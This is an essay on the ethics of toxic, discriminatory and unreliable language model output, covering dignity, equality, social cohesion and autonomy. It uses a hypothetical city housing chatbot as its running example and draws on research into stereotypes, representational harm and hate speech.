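# Ethical values at stake in harmful language model output: dignity, equality, social cohesion and respect for autonomy

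## Language models, harmful output and the values at issue

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. Developers train it on large amounts of existing text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid harm. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples, and many companies and public offices now run their own services on such models. Some of the resulting text insults people, puts some groups at a disadvantage, or is false. The ethical debate about such text concerns damage beyond one reader's feelings or finances, and four values come up repeatedly: dignity, equality, social cohesion and autonomy. People expect a just society to protect all four, so each gives those who build and run these systems a reason to prevent harm or to respect the people who read the output.

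### How an LLM produces text

Given some text, an LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the program draws a marker that ends the reply. LLMs answer questions the same way, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. Since the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) tell government users in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*.

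The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the web. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely. In shorter stages that follow, developers train the model on sample instructions with good responses, then on pairs of replies that people or other models have ranked, then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Many developers also add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

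Pretraining rewards a model for closely matching its training text, not for truth or decency as such. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, concluded in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model can do well by its training objective and badly by any social measure, because some of the text it mirrors is unjust. Jurafsky and Martin observe that if "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough, the model may come to link professors with men only. Weidinger and colleagues cite tests of GPT-3, a model from 2020, in which it paired "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Abuse is also common on the web, so abusive continuations have some probability, and early models sometimes produced them from harmless openings.

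Language models make false statements partly because their training text contains jokes, novels and lies, but a model trained only on true sentences would still make some. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model that has seen "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It would assign quite a high probability to "Leila owns a cat", although the pattern of words doesn't show whether she does. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) compares LLMs with the models used in weather forecasting, which are based on measurements of the atmosphere. An LLM is based on text, which is already somebody's account of things, and it can exaggerate the slant of that account as well as copy it.

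The later stages of training reduce all this but do not eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose evidence runs to December 2025, concludes that current techniques lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. In August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin still listed hate speech, demeaning stereotypes and confident falsehoods among the faults of current models. Figures such as the 23%, however, describe a system several generations old. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate, and finding the rate for a present-day service requires measuring that service.

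Fourie and colleagues liken an LLM to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of a correct number; on their view, no author stands behind the words. Readers still respond as if one did. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, calls this "experience-as-real" and argues that it does not depend on believing the system is conscious. People readily treat fluent, responsive text as meant. They can therefore feel insulted by text that nobody intended as an insult, and a wrong answer can carry the authority of the office whose name appears on the page.

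### A city housing assistant

Suppose a city puts an assistant built on an LLM on its housing website. The technology company that trained the model is its developer, and the city, which uses the model in a service, is the deployer. The assistant answers questions about rent, repairs and eligibility, and it recommends applicants for priority help. It has 100,000 conversations a month and gives one reply in each. Even if only one reply in a thousand is bad, the assistant gives 100 bad replies a month, or 1,200 a year, each to someone who may be about to lose a home.

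In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners. When two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it the following year, it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that the city still had the chatbot online days after the problem became public, and that Mayor Eric Adams defended that decision while conceding that some answers were wrong. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to end the project in January 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. The tests show that the chatbot gave such replies, but not how often.

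### Toxic, discriminatory and unreliable output

Toxic output is model text that insults, threatens or demeans people, or incites hatred of them. For example, a tenant might ask an AI housing assistant about rent arrears and get a reply that calls people on benefits parasites. Weidinger and colleagues found no single agreed definition of toxic output. They give the example of "queer", which was long a slur and is now a name many people choose for themselves, so how offensive it is depends on when it is used and who says it.

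Discriminatory output is model text, or a decision made with a model, that treats or portrays people worse because of a group they belong to. Suppose two families have the same needs, and the assistant recommends only one of them for housing because the other's surname looks foreign. This is an allocative harm, in which a group unfairly loses resources or opportunities. A representational harm comes from how text portrays a group, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. If the assistant remarks that migrant families tend to wreck their flats, it does representational harm even if the remark doesn't affect who gets housing.

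Unreliable output is model text that is false, misleading or more confident than the evidence allows. For example, an assistant might tell a tenant that applications certainly close on 30 June when they close on 15 June. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* for such replies, which sound plausible and helpful but contain inaccuracies.

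A single reply can fall under more than one heading. New York's voucher advice was unreliable because it misstated what landlords are allowed to do, and it also invited them to discriminate.

### The 2021 list of risks and its successor

The first long attempt by a major AI laboratory to put such harms in order was the DeepMind report already cited. Its authors began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it is now a historical document. They identified 21 risks in six areas:

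- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity;
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
- misinformation harms;
- malicious uses;
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as misplaced trust in a humanlike system;
- automation, access and environmental harms.

For each risk, they wrote a short fictitious dialogue and marked the risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They also tied some harms to values, arguing that causing a user to form a false belief threatens personal autonomy and that misinformation at scale can erode a community's shared trust.

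They deliberately left out the benefits of language models, so the list cannot be used to judge whether a given system does more good than harm. They also deliberately excluded harms from training, including the working conditions of people who label data, and risks that depend on one specific application, a category that includes the housing assistant's recommendations. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), a conference version that Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote, kept the 21 risks and the six areas but renamed some of them. For instance, "hate speech" replaced "toxicity" in the title of the first area.

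Many other lists of risks followed, often with different names for the same problem. In 2024 a team based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to merge them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. They started from an existing taxonomy and revised it until it covered all the risks. The two schemes classify the output discussed here in much the same way.

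| Kind of output | Weidinger and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic language | Exposure to toxic content |
| Discriminatory | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; lower performance by social group | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; unequal performance across groups |
| Unreliable | False or misleading information; material harm from it; advice to act unethically or illegally | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |

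The match is not perfect. "Exclusionary norms" (such as the assumption that a family is always a married man and woman with children) no longer has its own heading. "Toxic content" now includes pornography and encouragement of illegal acts, which makes it wider than the definition above. The repository's short descriptions list autonomy and social cohesion among the things that misinformation undermines, but dignity does not appear in them. Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or how severe each risk is, so a city could use their 24 subdomains as a checklist and still not know which risks should worry it most, or why.

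### What a just society protects

Answering "why" requires an account of justice. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave an influential one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later books. He treats society as a system of cooperation among free and equal people, and a just society as one whose terms of cooperation are fair. People are free in that they can form, revise and pursue their own view of a good life, and equal in that they all have the basic capacities needed to take part. Fair terms are those they would accept without knowing their own class, talents or religion. People who also didn't know their own surname would be unlikely to accept a housing queue that penalises applicants with certain surnames.

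Computer scientists sometimes borrow a narrower idea from Rawls. Jurafsky and Martin mention an evaluation that is fair "in a Rawlsian sense" if it maximises the welfare of the worst-off group. For Rawls, this requirement is only part of a principle governing social and economic inequalities, and it ranks below equal basic liberties and fair opportunity. A model could meet it and still demean the people it serves. Rawls was also writing about a society's main institutions, which are much closer to a city's system for allocating housing than to a single conversation with a model.

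The four values can be read as parts of what fair terms secure.

Dignity, in the civic sense most relevant to a public service, is a person's public standing as a full and equal member of society. Philosophers disagree about its source, but calling a tenant a parasite on a city website attacks it under all the main accounts.

Equality includes both fair shares and relational equality, the view that it matters most whether people relate to one another as equals. An assistant that gives people lower marks for having foreign surnames violates both.

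Social cohesion is the trust, sense of belonging and willingness to cooperate that hold a society together. It belongs to a whole population, so language models are more likely to damage it through many replies than through one.

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and run their life by their own judgement. A tenant who plans around a false deadline given by a language model has made a choice, but has based it on the system's error.

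### From values to duties, and from harms to wrongs

A value is something worth protecting or honouring, while a duty is something that a particular person or organisation must or must not do. Deriving a duty from a value takes an argument. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses values as questions for annotating text, such as whether the people in the text are free to make meaningful choices, or what would happen to social cohesion if the text spread widely. An unwelcome answer identifies a concern but not who should act on it. The charter in *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open LLM, is closer to a set of duties, under which the AI should refuse harmful requests, protect against discrimination and avoid "paternalistic interventions". These instructions are addressed to the model, but if Fourie and colleagues are right that an LLM is a tool, it cannot be held responsible for a breach,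 though the people who train and deploy it can.

The duties that matter most for them are to prevent harm and to respect autonomy. Preventing harm means taking reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Respecting autonomy means not deceiving or manipulating people, or needlessly overriding their own decisions.

Philosophers also separate harms from wrongs. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is a breach of what others owe them and can occur without a measurable setback. Suppose the assistant gives two tenants the false June deadline. One waits, misses the real date and loses a year on the list. The other had already applied in May and loses nothing. If the city knew that the assistant often got dates wrong and still presented it as dependable, it has arguably wronged both tenants, though it has harmed only one. People can also be harmed without being wronged, as when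 a family comes second in a fair ranking for the last available flat. An assessor who counts only losses will overlook the tenant who applied in May, but looking only for wrongs may miss accidents that the city could have prevented cheaply.

### The order of the assessment

An assessor of the housing assistant first describes what it replied or recommended, whom the output reached, how often such output occurs and what followed. Judgement comes after this description because "the chatbot is biased" may mean a slur in one reply or a skew across thousands of recommendations, and these require different evidence. The assessor then tests the harm against each value separately, since output that does not affect autonomy may still be an affront to dignity. The next step is to establish what the developer should have fixed in the model, what the city should have checked before and after launch,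 and what either now owes the tenant. Finally, the assessor considers conflicts between duties, such as when a filter that stops the assistant from producing slurs also blocks a tenant who is trying to report one.

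## How to describe a harm before judging it

Most articles on the harms of algorithms never define harm, as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. Arguments about a system such as the city's housing assistant then stall, because one person means a rude reply and another means a family losing its flat. An assessor can avoid this by writing down five things about each incident: the output, who saw it, who it is about, what happened afterwards, and what would have happened without the output.

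The people who saw the output are often not the people it is about. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise a migrant family's application, and the summary includes a remark that migrant families are hard on their flats. The family may never have opened the website, so the city will not hear from them if it waits for users to complain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such people indirect stakeholders, and gives the example of patients whose doctor uses an LLM to take clinical notes.

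### Portrayal and allocation

The harm can be allocative, representational or both, depending on what followed the remark. If the caseworker moves the family down the list because of it, the harm is allocative. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes representational harm as affecting what people believe and feel about a group, and therefore the group's standing in society. It cites earlier research that found search engines returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

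Allocative and representational harm can each occur without the other. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) describes a hypothetical loan applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but the rating may lower their opinion of themselves.

### Patterns that no single reply shows

Weidinger and colleagues call a stereotype "pointwise" if one output is enough to reveal it, and "distributional" if it appears only across many outputs. Their examples of distributional stereotypes are a model that uses passive verbs more often with women's names than with men's, and a storyteller whose villains are never female.

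Suppose the housing assistant illustrates its answers with short stories about invented tenants. In one, Anna waits at home while her husband reports a leak, which is unobjectionable on its own. The assessor collects 2,000 stories, half about women and half about men, and finds that somebody else solves the problem for 600 of the women but only 200 of the men. This pattern is a distributional stereotype, and it makes it harder to say who saw the output, because each tenant may have read only one story and only the assessor has seen the pattern. If the pattern does harm, it does so by influencing many readers slightly.

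Stereotypes in a model's output can be flattering, and a filter for insults would miss those. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) generated 30 stories for each of 15 groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. "Martial arts" stood out in the stories about Asian characters, and words such as "determined" and "worked hard" stood out in those about women of colour.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, ran a much larger test on recent models. They fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and asked 23 models for a story of about 200 words set in one of 36 situations. Three further models then extracted the attributes that each story had added unprompted. Across ten languages this produced about 650,000 stories. For every pair of attributes the researchers computed the lift:

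lift = (share of stories with attribute *b* when the prompt sets *a*) ÷ (share of all stories with *b*)

They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580, and asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced 20 to 45 pairs that the raters judged harmful. All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 tended to put Jewish characters in finance. Yet leading models score almost perfectly on BBQ, a standard question-answering test of bias, on which Claude Opus scores 99.7%.

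In the housing stories, 60% of the women are passive, compared with 40% of all characters, so the lift is 1.5. With two groups of equal size, the lift can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if no man is passive. An assessor who copied the lift threshold from *StereoTales*, whose attributes have about four possible values on average, would therefore report no stereotype.

Results also depend on the prompt. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, the number of harmful pairs tended to fall, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), the gender gap shrank for most models when the prompt included a single psychological attribute. The assessor should therefore keep the prompt with the output.

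### What a text does and what it causes

Researchers sometimes use "harm" for what a system does and sometimes for the effect on people. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate the two with a theory from the philosopher J. L. Austin's lectures, published in 1962. A speaker who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters certain words and, in doing so, makes a request. The effects come afterwards and are harder to predict, since the hearer may pass the salt, pass the pepper or do nothing. Likewise, the assistant's summary stereotypes migrant families, and its effects include whatever the caseworker then thinks and does.

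Many versions of speech act theory identify an act by what the speaker intended, which doesn't work for a program without intentions. Corvi and colleagues identify it by how a human reader would understand the text under ordinary language conventions. (Whether speech can degrade people when the speaker has no authority is a separate dispute.) Their taxonomy divides acts into three types, and then divides each type by how the text presents people. The examples here are invented.

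| Type of act | How the text presents people | Example from a housing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | As sharing a trait typical of their group | "Migrant families are hard on their flats" |
| Demeaning | As tainted or unwelcome | "Nobody wants tenants on benefits next door" |
| Demeaning | As outsiders | "Refugees are just different from our other tenants" |
| Demeaning | As one feature, even a flattering one | "Single mothers are so brave" |
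| Demeaning | As less than human | "People on benefits are parasites" |
| Erasing | As having no distinct needs | "Wheelchair users shouldn't get special treatment" |
| Erasing | As indistinguishable or non-existent | "Roma and Romanians are basically the same" |

Unlike demeaning, stereotyping treats a trait as a mark of real membership in a group, so a migrant family with a spotless flat seems untypical of migrants.

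For Corvi and colleagues, representational harm occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, one that gives some groups more status, power or resources than others. Allocative harm occurs when an output leads to a distribution that follows the hierarchy. To entrench a hierarchy, an output must present it as right, offer a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or redraw it, for instance by denying that one of the groups exists. Mentioning the hierarchy is not enough. An assistant that warns a gay tenant that some landlords discriminate does not support the discrimination. A filter that searches for the names of groups cannot distinguish outputs that mention a hierarchy from those that entrench it.

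The weak point in their account is that entrenchment happens at the moment of output. Once an assessor classifies a reply as stereotyping, the harm follows by definition and nobody has to observe it. This fits poorly with the aim of separating acts from effects. The taxonomy is more convincing as a vocabulary for describing the output, with the effects left open until there is evidence of them. It also deals with individual utterances, and they accept that it would need adapting for patterns such as the one in the stories about women.

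### Harm in thoughts and feelings

Chien and Danks begin with the people affected. They surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all relied on observable behaviour, such as discrimination or violence. They instead define the harm as potentially damaging changes in what people think, notice and feel, including about themselves, and treat behaviour as a symptom of those changes. In a real conversation they analyse, ChatGPT answered a question about famous soccer stars with a list of men. The answer withheld nothing from the user, but a girl who reads it might stop thinking of soccer as something for her. She might also become more determined to play, so the same output could harm one reader and not another.

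They also deny that a negative association is always objectionable. A model that rates less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately, and hiding that association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support borrowers need.

The two accounts disagree about whether a stereotyping reply is harmful if it changes nobody's mind. Corvi and colleagues would count it as harmful because it reproduces a hierarchy, whereas Chien and Danks would find no harm yet. An assessor can use the first account to describe the output and the second to decide which effects to look for afterwards.

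The effects of a reply are hard to measure, though. Chien and Danks recommend established psychological questionnaires, but concede that questions before and after every chat would irritate users and skew the answers, and that some effects take years to appear. Small effects are also hard to trace. If a reply lowers the chance of applying for housing by one percentage point for each of 10,000 readers, about 100 fewer people will apply, but no individual could prove that the reply was the reason.

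### Recording what is missing

Erasure is hard to describe because the evidence is an absence. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose six components that anyone who alleges it should specify. They apply them to a machine-written news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". Suppose a tenant complains that the landlord cut off the heating for three weeks, and the assistant summarises this as "heating was unavailable". The six components are then:

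- the target, or what has gone missing: the landlord's responsibility;
- the object of analysis: the summary;
- the base knowledge, which the summary should reflect: the tenant's complaint;
- the background conditions, a pattern that nobody should repeat: official records that play down landlords' misconduct;
- the alternative: "the landlord cut off the heating";
- the de-emphasis, or how the text hides the target: a phrase with no one acting in it.

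Comparing a text with the base knowledge helps prevent unfair accusations of erasure. If the tenant never wrote who cut off the heating, the summary did not erase that information. This definition is also wider than that of Corvi and colleagues, which concerns the erasure of social groups, because the target can also be a topic, a viewpoint or a language.

Liu and colleagues examined nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that researchers rarely stated a better alternative. One team measured how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name, then compared that with the country's share of the world's English speakers. It was unclear why the two figures should match, so it was also unclear what a mismatch would show.

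### Would the person have been better off?

The last entry in the record describes what would have happened without the output. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which a decision harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. The size of the harm is her welfare without the decision minus her welfare with it. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's description of harm as a setback to interests is comparative in the same way.

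A claim that someone would have been better off without an output needs a specific default for comparison, as *Counterfactual harm* (2022) emphasises. A tenant who gets a vague reply from an assistant may be no worse off than with no reply, but worse off than with the telephone line that the assistant replaced.

The first hard case is a false answer that does no damage. Suppose all 100 of the assistant's bad replies in a month give tenants the wrong application deadline. Sixty of the tenants have already applied or check the date elsewhere, and lose nothing. The other 40 miss the deadline, but ten of them would have missed it even without the assistant, because they would have relied on a city leaflet with the same mistake. The month's record contains 100 false answers, 40 missed deadlines and, on the counterfactual account, 30 harmed tenants.

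The 60 who lost nothing were plausibly not harmed. The city may still have wronged them, as with the tenant who had already applied in May, so their cases belong in the record. Diberardino and colleagues describe a similar case in which a discriminatory algorithm rejects a job seeker for a job they would have turned down.

The ten are a more serious difficulty. Each relied on the assistant and lost a year on the waiting list, yet under this account none was harmed, because the leaflet would have had the same result. This is a form of the pre-emption problem, a standard objection to comparative accounts. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) calls the counterexamples seemingly fatal. Under causal accounts, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an event harms a person if it causes a state that is bad for them. *Quantifying Harm* tests whether the event caused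 an outcome below a default level of welfare. If the default is a place on the list for everyone who applies in time, all 40 tenants count as harmed.

Both totals are useful. A false answer led 40 people to miss the deadline, and 30 people would have been spared if the city had switched the assistant off. The city could estimate the second total by comparing the assistant's users with similar tenants who telephoned instead.

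In the second hard case, the assistant calls a tenant on benefits a parasite, but nobody believes the slur. The tenant takes it for a malfunction, applies for a flat and gets it. The tenant's housing and income are the same as they would have been without the slur. Feinberg classed merely unpleasant experiences as "hurts" and "offenses", which become harms only when they impede an interest, so on the counterfactual account the slur may do little or no harm.

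A slur can still hurt someone who does not believe it. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce that stereotype and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. Although they knew they had provoked the insults themselves, their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, they became more conscious of stigma, and their esteem for their group fell. Their individual self-esteem did not change measurably.

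The study had no comparison group that did an equally tiring task without the stereotypes, so it cannot show how much of the distress came from the insults. Participants had also reported earlier discomfort with the stereotype, and the researchers had screened out applicants at risk of renewed trauma. The result is good evidence that people can feel worse after reading text they have reason to dismiss, but weak evidence of how much an ordinary tenant would suffer. The counterfactual account can include distress by treating peace of mind as an interest. It has more trouble with the objection that a city website should not call anyone a parasite, however little it hurts, because that objection is about being wronged.

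### Where descriptions go wrong

A common failure is to measure whatever is easy to score. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, call a measure valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. They repeat an earlier criticism of a test item about whether liking Norwegian salmon affects an exchange student's choice of activities, in which it is hard to see who could be harmed. They also compare three popular measures of stereotyping. One counts words that set a group apart, another compares how positive the text is when only the group changes, and the third averages emotional scores for individual words. The three capture different things on different scales, and none defines an acceptable level.

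Truong and colleagues attribute such problems to researchers going straight from a broad concern to a metric. They recommend first defining the harm or benefit, which differences between people should not affect it, and which differences justify unequal treatment. For the assistant's recommendations, the benefit might be priority for a flat, which the applicant's surname should not affect but the household's need could. Researchers can't learn about any of these from a fall in the number of rude replies.

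Using a model as the judge is another shortcut that can miss how serious some harms are. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models' ratings of harmfulness broadly agreed with people's, with a correlation of 0.62, but the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income. Several of these matter a great deal in a housing office.

*Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that a vague label such as "algorithmic bias" can obscure who is harmed. Members of the affected group can often supply that detail. In Kim et al.'s study, a private tutor knew from colleagues that parents in some districts wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor based a test on this preference, which a checklist limited to race and gender would not have suggested.

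Finally, assessors sometimes record an anticipated harm as an observed one. Chien and Danks present the effects of the soccer conversation as questions about what might happen to a reader. In *StereoTales*, "harmful" means that British raters judged an association harmful, even when it came from stories in Hindi or Arabic, and nobody measured the stories' effects on readers. Kim and colleagues did measure changes in people, but only in 20 of them and over a single session. If the city's assessor suspects that the remark about migrant families discourages them from applying, the accurate entry is "may discourage applications" until somebody has compared application numbers.

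## Toxic output and dignity

People who object when a city website calls a tenant a parasite, even if the insult does no lasting harm, usually appeal to dignity. The term "dignity" has two meanings, which lead to different conclusions about a chatbot.

### Inherent worth and civic standing

In one sense, dignity is the worth people have simply because they are people. Immanuel Kant contrasted it with price in 1785, arguing that people, unlike things that have a price, can't be replaced by an equivalent. Catholic teaching bases a similar view on the belief that God made human beings in God's image, and Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Nobody can lose this kind of dignity, so a slur may fail to respect a tenant's worth but can't reduce it. The moral question is therefore mainly about the conduct of whoever let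 the slur through.

Civic dignity, by contrast, is public standing, so it can rise and fall. *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (Simpson, 2013) explains how "dignity", a word associated with rank, came to express the egalitarian idea that everyone holds the same rank. On this view, acting against someone's dignity means treating them as if they belonged to a lower caste. Segregation laws lowered the civic dignity of Black Americans without changing their inherent worth. Whether toxic output also lowers people's civic dignity is partly a question of fact, so the concept is more useful to an assessor, but claims about it are easier to dispute.

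### Waldron's argument from assurance

Much of the debate responds to Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who defended laws against hate speech in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Waldron is mainly concerned with public and lasting material, such as posters, leaflets and websites, that denies the equal standing of a vulnerable group. Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

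1. In a just society, citizens treat one another as free and equal members in good standing.
2. Citizens also need to know that others will treat them this way. Without that assurance, they cannot pursue their aims or take part in politics without fear or shame.
3. The assurance comes largely from what their society looks and sounds like.
4. Public hate speech changes how society looks and sounds. It undermines the assurance of its targets, and it assures other bigots that they are not alone.
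5. A few incidents can do disproportionate damage, so the law should forbid such speech.

Waldron puts more weight on what hate speech is than on what it leads to. A flyer that reads "Muslims Out!" takes away some of the assurance just by being on display. Lepoutre counts this as an advantage, because Waldron does not have to prove that flyers make their readers more prejudiced. But it also makes the argument depend on the speech being public, and a reply on one tenant's screen does not change what the city looks like to anyone else.

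The housing assistant is still an unusual case, because its reply appears under the city's own name. A Muslim who reads a stranger's flyer can look to public bodies for assurance that the stranger is wrong, but for this one tenant the insult comes from a body that should provide that assurance.

### Does speech really lower anyone's standing?

Simpson agrees that hate speech expresses contempt for its targets and in this sense goes against their dignity, but holds that a case for legal restrictions must also show that it lowers their standing in the wider society. Simpson imagines a man who treats a mixed-ethnicity couple at work as inferior. The law and most people's attitudes affirm the couple's equality, so the man is cruel but also mistaken about their status. Defenders of hate speech laws often compare hate speech to pollution, where a single act may injure nobody but add to damage that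 does. Simpson accepts the comparison as a way to frame the issue, but wants evidence that hate speech helps to create social hierarchies and isn't just a by-product of them.

Simpson's other criticism is that people in a despised group lack assurance because some of their neighbours really do despise them, and a ban on saying so leaves the contempt in place. Simpson adds that abuse with no real prejudice or hostile intention behind it would probably not seriously threaten anyone's assurance. Simpson wrote this a decade before modern chatbots, but it fits the parasite reply well, at least if the tenant knows how the assistant works. The tenant might still draw conclusions about people from the reply, such as that these remarks are common in the text the developer used, or that city officials didn't care enough to test the assistant before tenants used it. The second conclusion, if true, would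 be a reasonable ground for insecurity.

Jonathan Seglow, in *Hate Speech, Dignity, and Self-Respect* (2016), objects that people's civic status has many sources besides speech, and argues that much of the harm is damage to the targets' self-respect. On this account, a single private reply could cause harm. The evidence from chatbots is mixed. After provoking insults from a chatbot, the South Korean students thought less of their group, but their self-esteem did not measurably fall. Self-esteem also differs somewhat from self-respect, since people can think poorly of their abilities and still insist on their rights.

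In *Words That Harm*, Bousquet (2022) defends Waldron against Simpson by arguing that hate speech not only persuades but is itself a form of discrimination, because being equal partly consists in how other people speak to you and about you. A teacher who promises that all students count equally, and then lets some of them denigrate others for their race, breaks that promise. Hate speech also sets norms, since one person's slur makes the next person's more acceptable, and the effects of slurs add up. Bousquet cites a 2019 survey in which 61% of Asian Americans, 52% of Black Americans and 46% of Latin Americans had experienced slurs or jokes about their race or ethnicity. Like a single slur, one restaurant that turns away Black customers has little effect on their place in society, yet nobody takes that as a reason to allow the restaurant to do so.

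The restaurant comparison does not settle the matter, because a restaurant that turns someone away has excluded them regardless of what anyone thinks, while Simpson questions whether a slur excludes people at all. The survey shows that exposure to slurs is common, not that it lowers anyone's standing. Bousquet's classroom example is better evidence for the city because it depends more on the teacher's position than on the number of insults. A city that promises equal service and leaves a demeaning assistant running breaks its promise even if public opinion does not change.

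Bousquet's definition would still not cover some of the assistant's worst replies. It applies to false claims that members of a marginalised racial group have an inherent defect that would justify excluding them. "Migrant families are hard on their flats" might qualify if the reader takes "migrant" to mean people of certain races. "People on benefits are parasites" would not, because people of every race receive benefits and most have not received them since birth. An assessor who borrows a legal definition of hate speech should check which groups it leaves out.

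### Speech that ranks people

In her 1993 work on pornography, the philosopher Rae Langton offered a more direct link between words and standing. She drew on Austin's theory of speech acts, particularly on utterances that settle a matter, as when a referee calls offside, or change what is allowed, as when a parent sets a bedtime. Langton argued that speech can in the same way rank a group as inferior and make it permissible to mistreat its members. In her view, the speech act itself lowers the group's rank, before anybody reacts.

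The philosopher Ishani Maitra gives the example of a legislator in apartheid South Africa who declares, under the right conditions, that Black people may no longer vote. The declaration takes away their vote because the legislator has authority. Most people who shout slurs have none, just as a fan who yells "offside" from the stands has no authority to make a ruling. Philosophers call this the authority problem.

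Maitra proposes two ways in which ordinary speakers might acquire authority. In one example, a pupil called Arlo hands out tasks to the class while the teacher watches and doesn't object, so Arlo's instructions stand. In the other, friends can't agree on the details of a hike until Andy announces a plan, and their silence gives Andy the power to decide. Bousquet applies both to hate speech, comparing the government to the teacher and silent bystanders to the friends. The comparison with the teacher is doubtful, because a government that declines to punish a remark has not put the speaker in charge of anything and may still condemn the remark. Brown (2026), in *Reverse hate speech, pragmatics, and the authority problem*, finds the appeal to bystanders less convincing when members of an oppressed group attack members of a dominant one. Brown instead proposes that people can have an informal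 social authority that explains both kinds of case.

Langton later described how speech can degrade people in a way that relies less on rank. Speakers often presuppose a demeaning claim instead of asserting it, and listeners tend to accept a presupposition unless somebody objects. For example, someone who mentions walking the dog establishes that they own one. If the housing assistant writes "Even tenants on benefits can keep a flat tidy", it presupposes that such tenants are usually dirty, but a filter may classify the sentence as a compliment.

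### Whether a chatbot has authority

The housing assistant has a better claim to authority than someone shouting in the street. The city put it on an official website and lets it recommend applicants for priority help, which is a more explicit grant of power than Arlo got. If the assistant wrote that tenants on benefits go to the back of the queue, and staff followed that advice, the reply would rank those tenants in Langton's sense.

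"Parasite" is harder to classify, because the city has never authorised the assistant to judge anyone's worth. But it has not authorised its human clerks to do so either, and a tenant who heard the word from a clerk at the counter would reasonably take it as an insult from the housing office, at least until the office disowned it. The same seems true of the assistant. Its authority comes from the city, which can withdraw it by correcting the reply quickly, as a teacher can overrule Arlo.

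In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich argue that companion apps degrade women through speech, even though the apps have no public office behind them. A user can choose a partner's name, looks and personality, sometimes with a slider from "shy" to "flirty", and the partner never gets tired or leaves. Since most users are men and most of the simulated partners are feminine, Holdier and Weirich conclude that the apps present the ideal woman as someone without a will of her own. They compare her to a non-player character, a video game figure that no human controls and that exists for the player's sake. They also argue that the apps give users permission to treat partners as made to order. Their argument does not depend on whether users later behave worse towards real women, which they regard as a separate empirical question.

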